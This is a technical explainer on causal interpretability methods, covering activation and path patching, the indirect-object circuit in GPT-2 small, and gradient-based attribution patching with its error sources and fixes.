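# Cost and coverage in causal interpretability methods, from activation patching to attribution graphs

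## What causal methods measure and how their cost is counted

Causal interpretability methods identify which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. The methods are causal because the researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output, instead of only observing which parts are active. The most direct method, activation patching, changes one part at a time and reruns the network after each change, which is very slow on a large model. Researchers have therefore developed faster alternatives. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient, automated circuit discovery uses a heuristic to search for the responsible parts, and attribution graphs trace a computation through a substitute model that is easier to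 analyse. These alternatives differ in how much exactness they lose and where they lose it.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of units called neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be the next token.

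Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this machinery in a way that later work adopted. A head or an MLP adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up too. Since early outputs stay in the sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 as directly as that of a head in layer 8.

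A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose components are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is the subject of many case studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives its number of edges as 32,491. The count is this high for 156 components because each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which positions it attends to, and a value, which determines what it carries over. Counting an edge into each input, and counting the token embedding as a source, gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

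Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists this choice as a separate step in the usual workflow, after choosing a behaviour and before patching. The components can be heads and whole MLPs, or single neurons, and a researcher can also treat the same head at two token positions as two components. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) splits each head into four nodes, which gives over 79,000 edges for Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. Edge counts are hard to compare unless the graphs are built by the same rules.

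### Two prompts and a number

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, among other things. Deleting a component could damage any of this information. To find the parts that deal with the landmark, the researcher pairs the prompt with "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and little else. Pairing it with an Italian translation would reveal the parts that track the language. The prompt that shows the behaviour is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt.

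Measuring the behaviour also requires a metric. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all city names equally. The logit difference also suits a network that sums its components' outputs, because each output adds some amount to the difference, leaving aside a normalisation step. Probabilities are a worse metric because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

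Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the clean prompt and records the metric, then runs the clean prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one. In the definition of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the causal effect is the difference between the last two runs:

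effect of a component = metric(clean prompt, component set to its corrupted value) − metric(clean prompt)

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 3 with one head replaced, that head's effect is −1. Everything downstream of the head is recomputed, so this effect includes both the head's direct contribution to the output and its influence through later components. Researchers usually average the effect, or its absolute value, over many prompt pairs.

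A set of components and edges that seem to matter is a circuit, and a circuit needs a test of its own. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. They put this on a common scale as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the metric with only the circuit left clean, b is the full model's metric on clean prompts and b′ its metric on corrupted ones. With b = 4, b′ = 0 and m = 3.4, faithfulness is 0.85, which is the level Hanna and colleagues aim for with 1 to 2% of the edges. More is not always better here. Some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can score above 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that researchers have used the word for two different goals: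 finding the parts that help performance, and finding every part with an effect, harmful ones included. "How closely the circuit reproduces the full model" is the second of these, and a score of 1 is then the target.

### Counting passes

Compute is measured in passes. A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. A backward pass computes gradients, which measure how fast the metric would change with a small change in each activation. Exact patching needs one forward pass for each component on each prompt pair, so patching 144 heads on 100 pairs takes 14,400 forward passes. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small on the same pairs takes about 3.2 million. The saved clean and corrupted runs add only 200.

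Patching components one at a time takes far more forward passes when the components are smaller. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each token position as a separate node, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. A gradient method estimates the effect of every component at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

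| Target | Number to score | Passes for 100 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of GPT-2 small, exactly | 144 | 14,400 forward |
| Edges of GPT-2 small, exactly | 32,491 | 3,249,100 forward |
| Neurons of Chinchilla 70B at 1,024 positions, exactly | 2.7 billion | 270 billion forward |
| All components of either model, by gradient | any | 200 forward and 100 backward |

The number of passes is a fair measure of compute only within one model, since a pass through Chinchilla involves hundreds of times the arithmetic of a pass through GPT-2 small. Larger models have more edges, and each edge takes more compute to test. Mueller and colleagues could run exact edge patching on GPT-2 small and on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but it would have taken too long on their models with 2 and 8 billion. A count of passes also leaves out some work, such as training a substitute model before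 tracing anything through it and working out what the components in a finished circuit do.

### Coverage of what?

A method can cover many components but few of the edges between them. Patching every head shows which heads matter but not how they connect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B, which also receives A's output, boosts or dampens the result. Patching whole components gives the same results in both cases, so telling them apart requires patching individual connections.

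Coverage of prompts is a separate issue. An effect measured on one prompt pair may be specific to that pair, but averaging over a hundred pairs can make a component look unimportant when it has a real effect on only one prompt. Kramár and colleagues found a few such components, for instance ones that respond to a particular name.

Coverage can also mean finding behaviours that nobody chose in advance. A patching experiment can only find components that handle the difference between its two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find components that handle the person. It will miss those that establish that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both prompts. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input and the metric largely define the task. Testing all 32,491 edges does not widen this kind of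 coverage.

### Three places to lose exactness

Estimation error is the gap between an estimated effect and the effect a researcher would measure by intervening, so exact patching has none. A gradient-based estimate extrapolates from the metric's slope at the clean activation and is wrong if the metric curves between the clean and corrupted activations.

Search error is the gap between the circuit that a procedure returns and the best circuit under the same criterion. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form 2^32,491 possible subsets, and Sun cites a proof that finding the smallest adequate subset is computationally intractable. Every practical procedure therefore takes a shortcut. One is to score each edge alone and keep the high scorers, but Hanna and colleagues warn that circuits built this way are imperfect even when the scores are exact. Another is to remove edges one at a time, and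 the result may depend on the order of removal. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment where it did.

Scoring parts alone is a problem because their effects do not add up. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using a well-studied circuit of 26 heads with which GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. The sentence names two people, then says that one of them gave something away, and the right ending is the other's name. Replacing those 26 heads with their corrupted values lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is corrupted, so no single score for them could be right in both conditions.

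Substitution error is the difference between how a substitute model computes an output and how the original does. Interpretability researchers often re-express a network's activations as features, learned units that are each meant to represent one concept and of which only a few are active at a time. This loses some information, and Kramár and colleagues call it an open question how sparse the features can be while the reconstruction error stays tolerable. Even an exact intervention on the substitute may describe the original model badly.

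### What an exact measurement is exact about

Activation patching measures the true change in the metric for a specific intervention on specific prompts. The result depends on the direction of the intervention. Researchers can put corrupted activations into a clean run, as above, to see what breaks the behaviour, or put clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the first experiment finds both, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough for C to work, the results reverse. For one head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 2.58 on the name task by restoring it and 0.29 by corrupting it. When they ranked all heads both ways, the rankings correlated at 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differ by a single word,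 but at 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium.

Results also depend on the kind of corruption and the metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated an experiment that had located factual recall in the early-to-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Adding random noise to the subject's token vectors gave a clear peak around layer 16. Swapping the subject for a similar one gave a peak two to five times weaker. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On the name task with swapped names, measuring probability revealed one of the two heads that favour the wrong name, while measuring logit difference revealed both.

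These measurements are all correct answers to different questions, and the problem comes when a paper reports one of them as the head's importance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks researchers to name the quantity they estimate, the class of interventions and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its measurements to support a causal claim. They argue that "validation is not identification," so a good faithfulness score does not make up for the omission.

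In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examine one such assumption, that if patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, it will still do so after an earlier head has changed. Patching heads one at a time generally cannot test this, because the later head is recomputed whenever the earlier one is patched, and the earlier head keeps its clean value when the later one is patched. For two heads joined by a linear connection, and mechanisms that are at most cubic polynomials, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the possible mechanisms undetermined. With five heads, the figure is 71%. Kadu and colleagues then set two connected heads from the name circuit independently. Changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the single-head measurement remained a good estimate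 for that pair, though they treat the result as exploratory.

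## Patching by hand: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents the name circuit that Kadu and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand and measured every effect they report by intervening on the model, so those effects contain no estimation error. The circuit covers only attention heads, in one small model, on one kind of sentence.

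### The task and the corrupted prompts

A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their metric is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this metric and gives the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

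The corrupted prompts keep the template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, neither Alice nor Bob is the right answer. To remove a head altogether, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over such sentences, a procedure they call a knockout. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average as a constant. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, since they all repeat a name.

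### Working back from the answer

To find out which heads feed which, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. It measures how one head, the sender, affects one chosen place in the model, the receiver, by the direct route only. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of later heads. The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
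2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value. Save what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to that saved value, recompute everything after it, and record the metric.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every route through another head, leaving only routes through the residual stream and the MLPs. All senders can share the first two passes, so testing 144 heads against one receiver on 200 prompt pairs takes 58,000 forward passes, about twice as many as plain activation patching. The search then repeats this for each new receiver, although only heads in earlier layers can be senders.

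Wang and colleagues began with the final output as the receiver. Corrupting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (head 6 in layer 9 and so on, counting from 0) caused a large drop in the logit difference. The three heads attend mostly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the same names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers protect the model from confident mistakes.

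The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". Because a head's query determines where it attends, the researchers made the name movers' queries the next receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), had a significant effect. Corrupting all four along this path made the name movers attend more to "John".

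The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and their output could carry either the name or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that position is the stronger signal by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, which reverses the position but keeps the repeated name, lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Using random names in the same positions, which removes only the information about the name, lowered it to 2.45.

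Since the S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", its position must reach them through other heads. Patching the paths into their values identified four. Two are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which works only if some earlier head has copied each token's identity one position forward. Patching the induction heads' keys revealed two such previous token heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns to the duplicate token and induction classes. Conmy and colleagues later automated this search from output to input.

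| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy each token's identity to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Provide the same signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
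| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Most of them matter at only one or two token positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. All MLPs stay in place, and the circuit depends on their computation without describing it. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them together took the logit difference to −1.1.

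### Three tests, and the hardest one

With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. The circuit thus keeps 87% of the performance, though researchers have since disputed how to calculate such scores.

If a model contains two parallel mechanisms and either is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them will still score perfectly on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit is complete, the gap should be small for every set, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large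 as the original logit difference. One of the sets it found combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not tell from such mixed sets what the circuit was missing.

The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it changes the circuit's logit difference after some other heads have been removed. For example, without the other three S-inhibition heads, removing head 7.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. All 26 heads passed, but the standard was low, since two of the backup heads contribute about 1% of the original logit difference.

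Faithfulness reveals little on its own, as a simpler 13-head circuit shows. This circuit left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three blurry heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But it failed the completeness test even on random sets of heads, where the larger circuit passed. Both circuits did about equally badly on the sets found by greedy search.

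The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

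### Noising and denoising

Wang and colleagues corrupted parts of a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. The reverse, restoring parts of a corrupted run, is denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour when the rest of the model is intact. Denoising tests whether restoring a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back when the rest is corrupted, and neither result implies the other.

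They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer reads both words there and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" while "Peace" is still missing.

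The neuron's restored value comes from a clean run in which the head and both words were also clean, so the patch includes their effects and doesn't show that the neuron produces the behaviour alone. Denoising needs to restore only a cross-section of the circuit, one set of connections through which all the information passes. In the example, this cross-section consists of two paths. Noising everything else without breaking the behaviour requires keeping three paths clean, which is the whole circuit.

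Denoising a single component often restores too little to notice, while noising finds many components that matter but aren't specific to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a small change between the two prompts for exploration, since it eases both problems. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit is supposed to handle, then noising all the components outside it. Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences suit confirmation because they change every name and remove the repetition.

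### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with the name movers knocked out, heads that previously had only a slight effect were now the main contributors. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, now raised the logit difference. They classed as backups the eight strongest heads that belonged to no other class, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight look like weaker name movers, and the others attend to both names or mainly to the subject.

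The 5% accurately measures how much performance the model loses without its name movers, but it greatly underestimates how much they contribute when present, because backup heads compensated for almost all of the loss. Backup heads usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% to detect.

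Path patching to the final output keeps the other heads at their clean values while the sender changes, so they cannot compensate. This let Wang and colleagues find the name movers before they knew about the backups. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

### Other corruptions, other answers

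Wang and colleagues' experiments on the S-inhibition heads show how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters, because they patched the same four heads from several kinds of sentence. For a clean sentence of the form "Mary and John … John", the results were:

| Source of the patched values | What changes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | nothing | 3.55 |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | the repeated name | 1.77 |
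| "John and Mary … John" | its position | −0.99 |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | both | −3.16 |

A researcher who used only the sentences in the second row would conclude that these heads account for about half of the behaviour. With the sentences in the last row, the same heads reverse the model's answer.

Zhang and Nanda compared two corruptions on every head of GPT-2 small, restoring one head at a time over 500 sentences. One corruption replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and the other added random noise to the token vector of the second "John". They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the effect by the probability of the right name, each corruption found six of the 13 target heads, but the two sets differed. Swapping the name found three S-inhibition heads, one name mover and no duplicate token heads, while adding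 noise found two S-inhibition heads, no name movers and one duplicate token head.

Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although the head normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. This attention pattern largely disappeared, probably because a head in layer 0 reads the noisy vector directly. This is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names.

Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers with plain activation patching, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They conclude that recovering the full circuit takes path patching and a good deal of manual inspection. Finding the circuit therefore takes many hours of a researcher's attention, which a count of forward passes leaves out.

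### Patching a single direction

All these interventions replace a head's whole output. That output is a vector with many dimensions, and a concept may correspond to one direction in it, so researchers have also tried patching a single direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) × v

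*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the model makes no use of v. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units. On input x, the units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

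Patching from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The first unit doesn't affect the output, but its value differs between the two inputs, and the patch carries this difference over to the second unit, which does affect the output.

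Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They chose the MLP in layer 8, which is between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but plays no significant part in the circuit. An optimiser searched its activations for the direction that best transferred the position signal. Patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the MLP's output, which should make no difference to a genuine signal, the effect shrank to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% without the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole residual stream there lowered it by 123.6%.

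Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same test would reject correct answers. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obviously right direction, but it too has a part that the output ignores. Patching from 5 into 1 without that part gives 1.8, only a fifth of the full effect. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, because the patch changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. They see these results as facts about the geometry of representations, not as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference as the better measure because several components share the position signal, and they consider a component that shifts the logit difference by half important.

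The objection succeeds against the test of removing the disconnected part, but it does not explain the result for the whole MLP. Replacing all the hidden units in the three-unit network transfers the input, while replacing the whole MLP in GPT-2 small does not. Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues mention this but find it implausible, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The disagreement is mostly about interpretation, and Geiger is also an author of the published version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

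### Why researchers still pay for exact patching

Faster methods do not always work. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, decide how many closing parentheses to write after code such as "print(str(str(454". They needed circuits to compare with their own method, and first tried edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. It gave no circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so they went back to exact patching. Because they mention this only as a preliminary finding and report no scores, it is weak evidence about the method in general.

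Even then they could test only attention heads, and left all the MLPs in the circuit. They patched each head at each token position, then added the head-position pairs with the strongest effects until faithfulness reached 0.9. Measuring effects exactly does not guarantee a circuit small enough to understand. Five pairs were enough for three parentheses in CodeLlama-7b, but two parentheses in GPT-2 XL took 8,179, an average of nearly seven positions for each of the model's 1,200 heads.

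*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for path patching by testing fewer heads. It selects them using scores from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a model to make it smaller. A pruning method can score every head from its weights and activations after only a few forward passes. *APP* combines an existing score with a new one based on the difference between clean and corrupted activations, and runs automated path patching only on heads that pass at least one of them. This selection removed 56% of the candidate heads on average and reduced computation by 60 to 93%.

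Pruning made the search faster, but the heads it found in the GPT-2 models restored less of the logit difference. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the full search returned 21 heads that restored 97% of the difference, while the accelerated search returned 19 heads, 18 of them the same, that restored 82%. In GPT-2 large, the full search returned 193 heads that restored 93%, and the accelerated search returned 92 that restored 68%. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the 36 heads from the accelerated search did as well as the 62 from the full search. Andersen and colleagues still test each remaining head by intervening, so pruning adds no estimation error, but it does add search error because path patching cannot recover a head that pruning has removed.

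### What one patch establishes

The effect of patching the S-inhibition heads can serve as an example of a properly stated claim:

*In GPT-2 small, on sentences from these 15 templates, replacing the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 with their values from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, and recomputing everything after them, changes the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99.*

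The general form of a patching result includes the model, the prompts, the component, the source of the new values, the metric and the size of the change. For a path patch, it must also include the receiver and the heads held fixed.

Wang and colleagues needed attention patterns and several other patches to support the further claim that these heads inhibit attention to the subject. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a similar standard for whole circuits. Strong evidence requires that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples.

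The effect of patching a component also does not predict the effect of a different intervention on it. In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues amplified ten heads that write the right number of parentheses directly to the output, and accuracy on the four-parenthesis task rose from 0 to about 100%. When they also amplified five heads that exact patching had identified as important at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%.

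## Attribution patching: estimating every component's effect in Pythia-12B

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for every component by assuming that the metric's slope at the clean activation stays constant up to the corrupted value. Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* (2023), although researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. Kramár and colleagues later compared attribution patching with exact patching in the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and explained why it misses some important components.

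### Three passes for every estimate

Take one component, with activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Let f be the metric on the clean prompt as a function of this activation alone, with everything after it recomputed. The exact effect is f(a′) − f(a). A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

f(a′) = f(a) + f′(a)(a′ − a) + ½ f″(a)(a′ − a)² + …

Attribution patching keeps the slope term and drops the curvature term and all later ones. Subtracting f(a) from both sides leaves

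estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric at the clean activation

An activation is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If a head outputs (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (3, 1) on the corrupted one, the difference is (2, −1). With a gradient of (−0.5, 0.2), the estimate is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.2 = −1.2. The estimation error is the sum of the dropped terms. It is zero if the metric is linear in the activation, and it tends to grow with the size of the patch.

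Two forward passes compute both activations of every component. One backward pass computes all the gradients, because backpropagation works back from the metric layer by layer, using each layer's gradient to compute the previous layer's. Every estimate starts from the same unpatched clean run, so one set of gradients works for all of them. Each component's estimate then takes only a short multiplication.

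Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Activation patching takes 120,000 forward passes to patch each of the model's 1,200 heads at every position. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

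The estimates are also additive, which exact effects generally are not. An MLP's estimate equals the sum of its neurons' estimates, and a head's estimate equals the sum of its estimates at each token position. But a sum of separate slopes cannot show when two components matter only in combination, so Nanda considers the method badly suited to studying how components work together. A variant of the formula does score the edges between components.

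### Small patches and large ones

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the name task in GPT-2 small. The two methods agreed well for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, and for most whole layers. The estimates were poor for the first MLP and very poor for the entire residual stream.

Much of the error in estimates for the residual stream comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Lengthening the vector therefore doesn't change what the layer receives, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. This matters little when patching one head, because its output is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream. But patching the whole stream can involve a large change along its own direction, which the estimate leaves out.

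A two-dimensional case shows the size of the error. Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1), both of length 1. Rescaling leaves the corrupted vector at (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1) because it ignores the loss of the first coordinate. Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient, which here gives exactly the right answer. Kramár and colleagues found, in the same simplified setting, that this change generally improves the estimate when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but mostly worsens it when the angle is small, as it is when a patch changes only one head or neuron.

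Attribution patching's inaccuracy on non-linear effects can be useful. When a name mover head is disabled, backup heads compensate in a strongly non-linear way that a linear estimate doesn't capture well. Nanda therefore expects the estimate to flag the name mover as important even if the model would compensate fully.

### How a component goes missing

Kramár and colleagues concentrated on small components because there are too many to patch exactly. In some experiments they scored every neuron, and in others every head's query, key, value and output. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons each, so scoring every neuron separately at each token position means scoring about 737,000 neurons per token in the prompt.

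The researchers used short prompts because they had to compute exact effects to check the estimates. One prompt pair tested which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing replacing Barcelona in the corrupted version. Another used a single sentence from the name task. The researchers measured effects on the negative log probability of the right answer and ranked components by the absolute size of the effect. Many components with large true effects had low estimates, especially keys and queries. The researchers traced these underestimates to two causes.

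The first cause is saturation. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, which is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the input to this curve is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one:

- The weight falls from sigmoid(8) = 0.9997 to sigmoid(−2) = 0.119, a true change of −0.880.
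- The slope at 8 is 0.000335, and the input moves by −10, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.003.

The head has stopped attending to a position that had almost all its attention, and the estimate is about 260 times too small. If we start from the other end, the slope at −2 is 0.105, which predicts a change of +1.05 when the true change is +0.880. Overestimates like this do less harm because an exact patch can expose them later.

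The other cause is cancellation. A component may push the metric one way directly and the opposite way through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate of that effect is −0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. If the gradient instead understated the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total would be 0.0975, which would only move the component up the list.

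### Two repairs

AtP* is attribution patching with a fix for each cause. For saturation, Kramár and colleagues use the QK fix, which applies to queries and keys. It recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example above, the estimate becomes −0.880 times the gradient of the metric with respect to that attention weight.

For queries, the fix combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the attention calculation in one forward pass. Keys are harder, because every later position can attend to the same key. Changing one key leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to each other, so the fix takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, rather than the cube that recomputing each case separately would take. In total, the fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

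Neurons have a similar problem because their activation function also has a flat region. The researchers avoided it by measuring each neuron's activation after that function, so the linear estimate doesn't include the function.

GradDrop, the fix for cancellation, runs the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every path through that layer from the estimate. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of a component's estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

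Suppose the component with the cancelling effects is in Pythia-12B and its indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any one of the other 34 layers leaves the original estimate of 0.0025. The combined score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.0025) / 35 = 0.031. This is still below the true effect of 0.05, but it is 12 times the original estimate and probably high enough for a researcher to notice the component.

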